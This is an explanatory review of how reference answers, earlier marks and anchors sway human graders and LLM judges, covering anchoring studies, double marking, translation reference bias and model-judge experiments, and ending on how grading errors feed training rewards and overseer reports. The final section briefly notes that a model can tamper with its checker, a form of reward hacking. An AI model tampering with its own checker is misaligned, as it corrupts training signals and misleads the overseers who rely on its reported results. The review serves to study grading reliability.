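Marking against a key may also help students judge their own work more accurately later, without one. In the 2019 experiment, both groups first estimated their marks with no definition in view. From the second text on, one group had already seen the keys to earlier texts on other subjects. That group's average error was 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the group that never saw a key.

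The weakest third seemed to gain the most, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.34, while the strongest third barely changed (0.19 and 0.20). But again, the difference in gains wasn't statistically significant. In the 2018 experiment, weak and average students did improve significantly from text to text, while strong ones stayed level. Every student had some kind of key, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Nederhand and colleagues think this unlikely because students in other studies practised estimating their marks without a key and didn't improve.

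Students may have partly just learned to give themselves lower marks. In 2019 they also predicted their score before each test, and those who had seen keys made lower predictions. This removed most of the overconfidence among weak students. Average students had been about right before, so they now predicted scores that were too low, and their error was 0.24 instead of 0.18.

### How far the comparison with models goes

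Students with a correct key accept too many wrong answers, while models with a wrong reference reject too many correct ones. The keys differ as well as the graders, so this isn't a fair comparison of students with models. Han and colleagues' solar-cell experiment is a case in between, in which Qwen3-14B graded its own answers against a correct key. The last row, from the swapped-reference study, shows GPT-4o grading school science answers against plausible false references.

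| Grader | Key | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue students, own answers | Correct | 42% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B, own answers | Correct | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, supplied answers | Wrong | 60.5% | 93.7% |

GPT-4o accepted so many of the wrong answers in the last row because they all matched the false reference. The false references also made it harsh on correct answers, since it was almost always right with the original references.

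Qwen3-14B didn't share the students' strong leniency when it had a correct key, but the tasks were very different. Most of the solar-cell questions had a number as the answer, which leaves less room for leniency than a nearly correct definition does. A fairer comparison would have models and students mark their own recalled definitions against the same key.

Students and model judges are most alike in how a correct key helps them. Without one, students overrated their answers, and the judges tested by Lin and colleagues approved too many answers by other models. A correct key reduced both problems but didn't always remove them. Even with a human-written reference, Krumdick's judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. Both students and judges make some errors because they don't know the answer and some because they use the key badly.

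The comparison holds less well for the reasons behind the leniency. A student remembers what they meant to write and may read it into an answer that doesn't contain it, but a model that gets its old answer in a new prompt has only the text. The students could also give partial credit and decide for themselves how close an answer had to be, whereas Krumdick's judges had to choose between two verdicts. Finally, the students seem to have become more cautious from one answer to the next, which a judge that grades each answer in a separate prompt can't do.

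The student experiments give only indirect evidence of what a wrong key would do. Suppose a student recalls a definition correctly, but the key has one part wrong. If the student treats the mismatch like any other, they might accept their answer about 42% of the time, the Purdue rate for answers that weren't fully correct. Krumdick's judges probably accepted about a quarter of correct answers when the reference was wrong. The student's leniency would then accidentally give some protection against a bad key.

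But students given a wrong key might notice that a definition was false, because they had just read the texts. Or they might trust the label "Correct Answer" over their own memory and reject an answer they had got right.

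## Do marks and answers already on view sway graders?

Students who mark their own answers have a stake in the result. Examiners, teachers and translation raters grade other people's work, but they can often see an earlier mark or a model answer. Experiments on these graders show how much seeing one can change the grade they give, though none of the human experiments described here deliberately used a false model answer.

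### Anchoring and its explanations

A value people have already seen can pull their later judgements toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. People then guessed the actual percentage. They guessed 25% if the wheel had shown 10 and 45% if it had shown 65, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for the same weakness.

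A simple ratio gives the strength of the effect:

pull = difference between the judgements / difference between the anchors

The ratio here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. It would be 0 if people ignored the wheel and 1 if they copied it.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more believable value and stop too early, so those who start at 65 end up higher than those who start at 10. This account is in some doubt because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from an anchor. Another explanation is selective recall. When people are asked to consider 65%, they think of reasons the figure might be high, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their own guess.

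People may also treat the anchor as information, which is often sensible. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) cites a study in which estate agents valued a house lower when its listing price was lower. Owners seldom pick a listing price at random, so the agents had some reason to consider it.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a number with no such value would still have an effect. In a mock quiz show with 116 students, some drew the number 1,930 from a bag and compared it with either the number of countries in the United Nations or the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates. Across five studies, people who knew more about the subject were less susceptible, but warning people about the effect did little to prevent it.

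Professional training doesn't remove anchoring either. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for a prison sentence of either 12 or 34 months. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, but their sentences were still almost 8 months longer after the higher demand. The pull is again about 0.36, though the match with the wheel is probably a coincidence.

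*Two Studies, one Result* (Schmidt, Bohrer and Merk, 2022) cites a meta-analysis which found that anchors relevant to the question tend to have more effect than random ones. An earlier examiner's mark should therefore be a strong anchor.

### Examiners who can see the first mark

Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 exam scripts, half of which still carried the first examiner's marks and comments. Removing those marks and comments considerably changed how closely the marks agreed. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, repeated the test with English and Classical Greek exams for 16-year-olds, using 200 scripts from each subject. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed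 and 100 with them visible.

| | Greek, removed | Greek, visible | English, removed | English, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the original mark | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Average distance from the original mark | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Scripts sent to the principal examiner | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

The Greek paper was out of 60 and the English paper out of 40. A script went to the principal examiner if the two marks differed by more than a tenth of the maximum.

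When examiners could see the original mark, the average distance fell by about two thirds in both subjects. The English marks moved much further in absolute terms. This fits the psychologist Donald Laming's suggestion, reported in *Examiners annotations practice and purpose*, that earlier comments influence examiners where the mark scheme leaves them unsure. Greek questions mostly asked for a specific response, while English examiners had to judge quality.

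In English, the two senior examiners gave an average of 25.3 when they couldn't see the original marks, compared with 22.1 from the original examiners. When they could see the marks, they averaged 22.7. Seeing the earlier marks thus removed about 80% of the difference.

Vidal Rodeiro offers two interpretations. Examiners may be unable to ignore the earlier mark, or they may see from the comments why the first examiner gave it and agree. Her results allow a rough test, because assistant examiners also re-marked all the scripts without seeing the original marks. In English, the senior examiners' marks correlated slightly better with the assistants' marks when the original marks were visible (0.74) than when they had been removed (0.68). If the original marks had only biased the senior examiners, the correlation should have fallen. Averaging the original mark with the senior examiner's blind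 mark would have given a correlation of about 0.75.

So showing the first mark had much the same effect as averaging two opinions. The resulting mark was at least as good, and perhaps a little better (the difference could be chance), but it was no longer an independent second opinion. In English, the principal examiner received 23 scripts instead of 103, and some of the other 80 may have had a first mark that needed correcting.

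The experiment can't show whether the marks or the comments had the larger effect, because examiners saw both or neither. Totals alone seem to sway examiners when they set grade boundaries. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees scripts on their perceived quality* reports that judges sometimes rank a script above one with a higher total, but do so far less often when they know the totals.

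### Suggested grades and other students' work

Teachers respond to earlier information in a similar way. In a 2009 German experiment, Katrin Dünnebier, Cornelia Gräsel and Sabine Krolak-Schwerdt gave teachers different information about a pupil's past performance before they graded the pupil's work. The grades shifted towards that information, according to Tobisch and Dresel (2016) in *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen*, a chapter on how pupils' backgrounds affect teachers' judgements. Schmidt and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that expertise doesn't necessarily protect against anchoring.

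Another student's work can raise or lower a grade. After an excellent exam, an average one may look worse by comparison (contrast) or benefit from the good impression (assimilation). In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) had participants act as a teacher and grade two students in turn. The first student's performance was either good or bad, and a separate task beforehand prompted participants to look for either similarities or differences.

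Participants who had looked for similarities tended to move the second grade towards the first, and those who had looked for differences tended to move it away. Over three experiments, the shift towards the first grade was larger than the shift away. Haar attributes this to selective recall, in which a grader who looks for similarities notices mostly what the two students have in common.

This suggests that instructions could change how a reference affects a model judge. Krumdick and colleagues prompted the judge to compare the two answers and point out mistakes, which means looking for differences. A human grader with those instructions might mark an answer, even a correct one, more harshly when it appears beside a polished reference. Haar didn't test model answers, so this is a guess.

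### The dispute over reference translations

The closest human parallel to grading against a reference comes from machine translation. Raters who don't know the original language can judge a translation by comparing it with a human one. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of human translation affects the ratings. They used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences and four professional English translations of each sentence. Four groups of five native English speakers, each group with a different reference, rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another five people, who knew Chinese, used the original sentence instead.

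Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference translation strongly biases raters. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it an average of 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", 2.8 when it was "But you can't choose that", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Over all 100 sentences, the four groups of raters had average scores ranging from 1.98 to 2.74. Agreement (kappa) was 0.197 for pairs of raters with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different ones.

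Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-examined the data and found mistakes in the margins of error. The original analysis had used too few random samples, drawn them in the wrong way and made the margins too narrow. After correction, the margins for the two kappas overlapped. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that the average scores of raters with the same reference could differ by up to 0.97, so the 0.76 range between groups might only reflect differences between raters.

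The objection about kappa is sound, but the one about the averages is weaker. Each group average combines five raters, so individual differences partly cancel out. Judging from Ma and colleagues' ranges for each group, chance would typically separate the highest and lowest of four such averages by about 0.3 points. A gap of 0.76 would arise by chance about 1% of the time, assuming the raters were assigned to groups at random, so the reference probably did affect how generous they were.

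Ma and colleagues then ran a different test, in which professional translators corrected only the errors in each machine translation. These corrections make good references for detecting bias because they keep the machine's wording wherever it is acceptable. If raters penalise unfamiliar wording, a good translation should score high against its own correction and low against an ordinary reference.

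This almost never happened. Scores against the two kinds of reference correlated at 0.885 for the same 100 Chinese sentences and at 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish translations. Scores from BLEU, a program that counts words and phrases a translation shares with the reference, correlated with the ratings against the corrections at only 0.40 and 0.59.

The two experiments measured different things. Ma and colleagues averaged at least 15 ratings of each translation and adjusted for how strict each rater was. This method can show whether a reference changes how translations rank against each other, but not whether an ordinary reference makes all raters equally stricter. Fomicheva and Specia's group averages do show that kind of change, so both findings can be right. Similarly, false solutions made Yeadon's physics judges far harsher but mostly preserved the order of the answers.

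The instructions matter too. Fomicheva and Specia asked raters how much of the reference's meaning a translation expressed, which measures adherence to the reference. If the reference is a loose translation, an accurate translation may deserve a low score by that measure.

The most telling result on wrong references comes from one Chinese sentence in the second experiment, which clearly broke the pattern. It scored high against its correction but below average against the ordinary reference. When Ma and colleagues checked it, they found a mistake in the reference. The raters otherwise showed no significant bias towards the reference's wording, but they still marked down a good translation when the reference was wrong. One case proves little, but Krumdick's judges made the same kind of false rejection.

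Some researchers avoid the problem by using the original text. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), bilingual raters compared each translation with the Chinese. Raters in a 2019 competition instead judged a human translation against another human translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raised the concern that the translation being judged might have lost marks simply for differing from the other one.

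### Model judges shown an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a score from an earlier round affects how a model judge grades an answer. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained either nothing about earlier rounds, a note that the answer was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a fail, but didn't tell the judges this.

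Each judge graded each answer 100 times for every combination of the three conditions and four randomness settings, a total of 192,000 attempts. About 185,000 gave a usable score. The table shows the difference between prompts with an earlier score and prompts with nothing about earlier rounds.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
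| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight drops in score are statistically distinguishable from zero, but those for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B are too small to matter much. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest drop relative to the usual spread of scores, at 0.71 standard deviations. The margin of error for Claude is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied a lot between the 20 answers.

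This may not be anchoring of the kind seen in the wheel of fortune experiment. Every earlier score was a fail, so the judges may have responded to the failure rather than to the number. GPT-4.1's scores for one creative-writing answer suggest this. It gave the answer 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score, and it hardly mattered whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation answer, however, the same judge's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score, not far below the human figure of 0.36. A test with high earlier scores could separate the two explanations.

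On that summarisation answer, the researchers also told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score. The size of the earlier score then no longer affected the grade, but having one in the prompt still lowered the grade by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

An experiment on real data more closely resembles grading against a wrong reference, because the model saw a false verdict. A company's system had sorted marketing messages into three categories according to whether they complied with its rules, and people had supplied the correct labels for 441 of them. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that the system had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when the prompt included the system's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, which the system had got right, the researchers added a false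 label to the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages it had first classified correctly.

Here the warning did help. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present, although the judge still switched to the false label on 7 of 163 messages. At least with this model, an instruction that fails when the judge gives a score can evidently work when it chooses a category.

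### A pull or a reason

A false label from an earlier round changed about 10% of GPT-4.1's correct verdicts. Wrong references in the finance experiment probably made judges reject about three quarters of the correct answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but anchoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A number already on view shifts a judgement without giving a reason for the shift, whereas a reference answer gives the judge a reason to reject any answer that doesn't match. The judge therefore doesn't need to settle on a value in between.

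Some findings about anchoring should still apply to references. Relevant anchors have more effect than random ones, and in the finance experiment wrong references did far more harm than irrelevant ones. The irrelevant references seem to have had little effect of their own, unlike the number 1,930 in the mock quiz.

Knowledge protects model judges less well than it protects people. People who knew more about the United Nations were less swayed by the random number, but a wrong reference lowered the judges' kappa most on questions they could solve. Being able to work out an answer doesn't help much if the judge treats grading as comparing two texts.

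Unlike a bare score, a reference with full working gives the judge a chance to find the mistake. A judge can spot the lost minus sign in the triangle reference, but it can't tell from "Prior score: 2.3" why an earlier judge was dissatisfied. Detailed working should therefore help a judge that checks it to reject a wrong reference, but it should also make that reference more persuasive to a judge that doesn't check.

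### When it makes sense to defer

Following a reference isn't always a bias. The formula Kumaran and colleagues used for an adviser who disagrees also works for references. The table applies it to yes-or-no verdicts and a reference that is right 95% of the time, assuming the judge and the reference err independently. The result depends heavily on the judge.

| Judge's accuracy alone | Chance that the reference is right when they disagree |
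|---|---|
| 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 28% |

A judge should defer whenever the reference is more reliable than its own verdict. A judge that is right 80% of the time should therefore follow this reference, even though the reference will be wrong in 17% of their disagreements, while one that is right 98% of the time should usually overrule it.

In practice, a judge model needs an estimate of its accuracy on the specific question, not its average accuracy across questions. By that standard, GPT-4o had good reason to overrule the reference answer to the annuity question.

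When marks are on a scale, an examiner who sees an earlier mark should usually settle on a mark between that one and their own. If the two examiners' errors are independent and have variances v₁ for the earlier mark and v₂ for the later one, the best weight for the earlier mark is v₂ / (v₁ + v₂). An examiner who is as reliable as the first should therefore move halfway towards the earlier mark. The English examiners moved about 80% of the way on average, which would be right if the earlier marks had a quarter of the error variance of the examiners' own marks.

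The senior examiners had a reason for what looks like too much deference. The original examiners had attended a full meeting to agree on a common standard, while the re-markers had only a shorter one. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. Random scores deserve no weight, but a judge can't identify them as random unless told.

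The case for deferring to the reference also changes as models improve. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at translation competitions in which experts had rated the human references along with the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best system beat it for all three pairs. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year, though many errors were minor. A rater in 2022 could usually assume that the reference was better than the translation under review, but by 2024 a rater could no longer safely assume this.

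## Can a correct reference mislead when many answers are acceptable?

Even a flawless reference translation is only one of many good translations, and the same is true of summaries, essays and proofs. Judging an answer by whether it is correct can therefore give a different verdict from judging it by whether it matches the reference, even when the reference has no errors.

Suppose a news article reports that a ferry company is closing two routes, blames fuel prices and will refund tickets. The reference summary mentions only the closures, and the candidate summary has one sentence on fuel prices and one on refunds. Both summaries are accurate. A judge that checks the candidate's sentences against the article will accept them, but a judge that checks them against the reference will find neither there and may reject both.

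A correct reference can often mislead when many answers are acceptable. Suppose an article contains 12 facts worth reporting, and the writers of the reference and the candidate answer each pick four at random. They will share about 1.3 facts on average (4 × 4 / 12), so about two thirds of the candidate's accurate sentences will have no support in the reference. Real writers overlap more because they favour the most important facts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging the verdicts of several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the error.

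Proofs can differ in method as well as content. A standard proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 uses induction, with one step to show that the formula holds for n = 1 and another to show that each case implies the next. Another proof starts by writing the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). A judge that gives marks for the two induction steps would find neither in the second proof, even though that proof is complete.

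Matching answers to a reference can also make a judge too lenient. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Some questions lost context and gained valid answers that weren't in the key, and the judges tended to reject these. But the judges also tended to accept answers that contained the expected information, even if other parts had serious defects. Human annotators tended to reject an answer if any part of it had an error they considered important.

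### A reference summary beside the article

The clearest measurements come from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). The study used 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset that labels whether each sentence is faithful to the article. Of the 632 sentences, 320 contained errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the errors given the summary alone, the summary with a human-written reference summary, the summary with the article, or all three.

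In the table, a false rejection is a correct sentence that the judge flagged, and a false acceptance is a faulty sentence that it didn't flag. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences not flagged, so chance level is 0.5.

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% | 7% |
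| Reference | 0.552 | 85% | 5% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% | 16% |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 70% | 7% |

Giving the judge the reference without the article did not improve its accuracy, and the small drop could be chance. Adding the reference when the judge already had the article clearly lowered its precision, the share of flagged sentences that were really faulty. Precision was 54.4% with the summary alone, 73.9% with the article added, and 57.9% with both the article and the reference, so the reference removed 82% of the gain from the article.

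Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short summaries because this takes less work than searching the article for a supporting passage that may not exist. They didn't test this explanation. With the reference alone, the judge rejected 85% of correct sentences. If it had required support in both texts when it also had the article, it would have rejected at least as many. It rejected 70%, so the article must still have led it to accept some of them.

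All three authors work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down two predictions before running the reference conditions, and both held, but the record is in a private repository that outsiders can't check. The result also comes from one judge and one set of summaries. The judge read each summary three times, and a complaint from any reading counted, which probably raised false rejections in every condition. A small language model then decided which sentence each complaint was about, and no person checked its decisions. However, a stricter matching rule gave the same ranking of the four conditions, and two further runs of the reference conditions gave almost the same accuracy.

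### Questions with one right answer

On HaluEval, a question set that pairs each correct answer with a false one, the same judge did much better with a reference. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw only the question and answer, 0.852 when it also saw a passage with the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the passage. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by 0.051, but in the news experiment it lowered accuracy by 0.151.

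Part of the reference's advantage over the passage is automatic, because a correct answer in this set repeats the reference, which makes a false rejection rate of 4.4% easy to reach. A fairer comparison is the share of false answers the judge caught, which was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage.

Hiding the question as well as the passage made the judge more accurate. It rejected 54% of correct answers when given the question and the answer, but only 20% when given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer, which acted as a reference. If so, a bad self-reference can mislead a judge even when it isn't asked to write one. The two prompts also differed in wording, which might explain some of the gap.

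### A document about something else

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested a plausible but wrong source. The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that AI systems wrote from supplied passages and in which people labeled the errors. They replaced each answer's passages with those of another item of the same length and task.

| Shown with the answer | False alarms per error-free answer | Real errors found |
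|---|---|---|
| No source | 12.4 | 61% |
| Wrong source | 20.9 | 76% |
| Right source | 7.5 | 92% |

The judge found more of the real errors when it was given the wrong source. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the judge flagging more text overall, so some of the extra flags happened to be correct.

This test used a genuine document that belonged to another item, not a wrong reference answer. That makes it closer to the random references in the finance experiment, but those caused no surge in false rejections. The results probably differ because the judge was checking different things. An irrelevant reference answer doesn't contradict anything, but if the judge expects a document to support an answer, a document on another subject makes every sentence look unsupported. These false alarms can do further damage if a system revises its answers in response, which the same paper also tested.

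### Why references helped in another study

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its judges saw an instruction and two outputs and had to pick the one that people had preferred. Eleven open models judged 1,385 pairs from five datasets, with references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o also judged the pairs, so in its case the references were self-references. The table shows how often the judges picked the output that people had preferred.

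| Prompt | Eleven open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| Improved, no reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |

RefMatch tells the judge to pick the output more similar to the reference. RefEval presents the reference as an example of success and tells the judge to check facts against it and assess how closely each output matches it. The same kind of reference gave 74.0% with little guidance and 79.1% with RefEval, so the guidance mattered. For GPT-4o, matching alone was worse than having no reference.

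The most likely reason for the conflict with the news experiment is that Shi's judges chose between two outputs, while Kumar's judge had to accept or reject each sentence. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a judge scores each output as follows:

score = quality − penalty × distance from the reference

Suppose the penalty is 1 point per unit of distance from the reference, and two outputs with qualities of 8 and 6 are both at a distance of 3. They score 5 and 3, so the better one still ranks higher. If the pass mark is 6, however, both fail, although both would have passed without the penalty. The ranking reverses only if the better output is much further from the reference than the other. At a distance of 6, for example, it would score 2 and rank lower.

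Shi and colleagues also had judges score one output at a time, and RefEval again raised accuracy, from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven models. But they calculated accuracy by turning the scores back into comparisons, so a penalty on both outputs would still have cancelled out.

How much a reference helped also depended on what the judge already knew. GPT-4o's references gave weaker models knowledge they lacked, and the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, improved from 47.0% to 69.6%. Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own references and lost about a point on summaries. In the news experiment, the article already contained everything needed to check a summary, so the reference added little.

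The choice of tasks probably also contributed. Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming and open question answering, partly because these are more subjective, and used only summary pairs on which all annotators agreed. When one output is clearly better, similarity to a good reference is a reasonable way to identify it.

A better prompt is a less convincing explanation because RefEval includes an instruction to discourage content "that goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". A judge following it would have even more reason to reject the ferry summary's accurate sentences about fuel prices and refunds.

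### Proofs that take another route

Two correct proofs can use different methods, but they can't contradict each other. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to grade competition math proofs. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts known solutions into groups and finds the group most similar to the submitted proof. It then breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them and grades the proof. If a step contradicts the reference, the judge counts it as an error. This is sound when the reference is correct, but if the reference contains a mistake, the judge would also count a correct step that contradicts it as an error.

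They tested the method on solutions from the MathArena platform, written by twelve models, and on solutions to 90 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the shortlist solutions, so it was grading its own work on those problems. The table shows the average distance from the human grade, in points out of 7.

| Judge had | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
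|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Similar reference and marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Same, with the best marking scheme | 1.26 | 1.19 |

A similar reference helped a little on its own, but most of the improvement came from the marking scheme the judge built from it. None of these versions used a dissimilar reference, so the results don't show how much the similarity contributed.

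The errors also went in the opposite direction from those in the news experiment. Gemini could recognize complete proofs without a reference, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to attempts that made no progress. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a judge can't work out from one solution how much an unfinished attempt by another method is worth. This is a good reason to look for a solution similar to the attempt.

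Other graders have only one reference solution, and their prompts differ in how they treat alternative methods. The prompt that writes marking schemes in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on MathArena, tells the model to treat the official solution as "fully correct and authoritative" and include another approach only if that solution allows it. The grader's prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and the marking scheme as advice. The prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) tells the grader to match the steps of a valid alternative method to the parts of the marking scheme that serve the same purpose.

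If the official proof of the sum formula uses induction, the first prompt could produce a grading scheme that gives no points for the forwards-and-backwards proof. The other two prompts would let a judge give that proof full marks, provided the judge can recognize on its own that the method is valid.

### Essays without an agreed order

People may not agree on which essays are better. Yeadon and colleagues had their five models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, for a total of 275 essays. Five people had also marked them, but the average correlation between two people's rankings was only 0.05.

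The human markers had used a guide that listed course content and ideas an essay might include. Giving the models this guide raised the average mark they gave only from 52.4 to 53.6 out of 100, compared with 66.3 for the human markers. The guide also made Grok's and DeepSeek's marks less accurate.

The researchers then added 25 example essays with their marks. The models' average mark rose to 64.0, and their average errors, which had ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 points, fell to between 3.0 and 5.9. But their ranking of the essays still barely correlated with the human markers' ranking. The examples had shown the models what a typical mark looks like but not which essays deserved higher marks. A marker who gave every essay about 66 would also have had a fairly small error. Since the human markers barely agreed among themselves, we can't use their ranking to tell whether the models were wrong about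 any particular essay.

### Choosing the answer to compare with

Some researchers have treated the influence of a reference as useful. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, found that GPT-4 changed its scores and verdicts on most pairs of answers when it had a reference. They trained their own judges to use references so that a developer could change a judge's preferences by swapping the reference instead of retraining the judge. On an open-ended task, the winner may therefore depend on which acceptable answer the developer chose as the reference.

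Many benchmarks instead compare every model's answer with one from a fixed opponent. The judge's prompt doesn't present the opponent's answer as correct, but the choice still affects the ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five judges compare the answers of 22 models to 750 prompts, covering every possible pair of models. They then checked how well the comparisons with a single opponent reproduced the full ranking, using Kendall's tau:

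τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.818. There are 231 pairs of models, so about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma as the opponent and about 21 with o3. The choice of opponent mattered more when the researchers compared the results with a ranking based on human votes, where tau ranged from 0.324 for o3 to 0.581 for Qwen3 32B.

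o3 caused a problem because it was the strongest model. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to o3, the result doesn't show which of them is better. Very weak opponents cause the same problem because nearly every model beats them.

This also affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting that one model beats another 55% of the time requires about 617 prompts on which the two models get different results. With o3 as the opponent, only 45% of comparisons meet this condition, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts (617 / 0.45), nearly twice as many as it has.

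A strong model's answer can therefore work well as a reference for judging other answers but poorly as the answer they are compared against. GPT-4o's answers helped Shi's judges choose between two other outputs, but an answer compared directly with o3's usually loses.

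## What happens when these grades feed training and oversight?

A mistaken grade can do further harm in a self-verification pipeline because the grades are meant to be acted on. A model answers a question, grades its own answer with or without a reference, and passes on the grade. The grade can then serve as a reward in training, a filter on training data, a prompt to revise the answer, or a report to a human overseer.

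The error has a different effect in each use. The table shows these effects for the lease question from the finance experiment, where the right answer is $7,875. In this example, the judge follows an invented wrong reference of $8,750.

| Use of the grade | Answer of $7,875 (right, rejected) | Answer of $8,750 (wrong, accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training makes it less likely | Training makes it more likely |
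| Filter | It drops out of the training data | Later models learn from it |
| Prompt to revise | The model may change it to $8,750 | It stands, and the revising stops |
| Report | The overseer sees a failure | The overseer sees a success |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found four places where errors enter. The reference can be wrong, a program can extract the wrong final answer from a response, the checker can make a mistake, or the model can tamper with the checker. Even a flawless checker would not fix wrong references, which affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded steps in maths solutions.

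False rejections do less harm when grades are used to filter training data than when they are used as rewards, because a filter discards a right answer without training the model against it. But wrong answers that the grader accepts stay in the data. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 self-graded answers, about 1% of the accepted answers were wrong when the grader used an outside reference, and about 13% were wrong when it used a self-reference.

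### Eight answers to one question

Many laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question several times, a checker compares each answer with the reference, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), what counts is how an answer's reward compares with those of the other answers to the same question:

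advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

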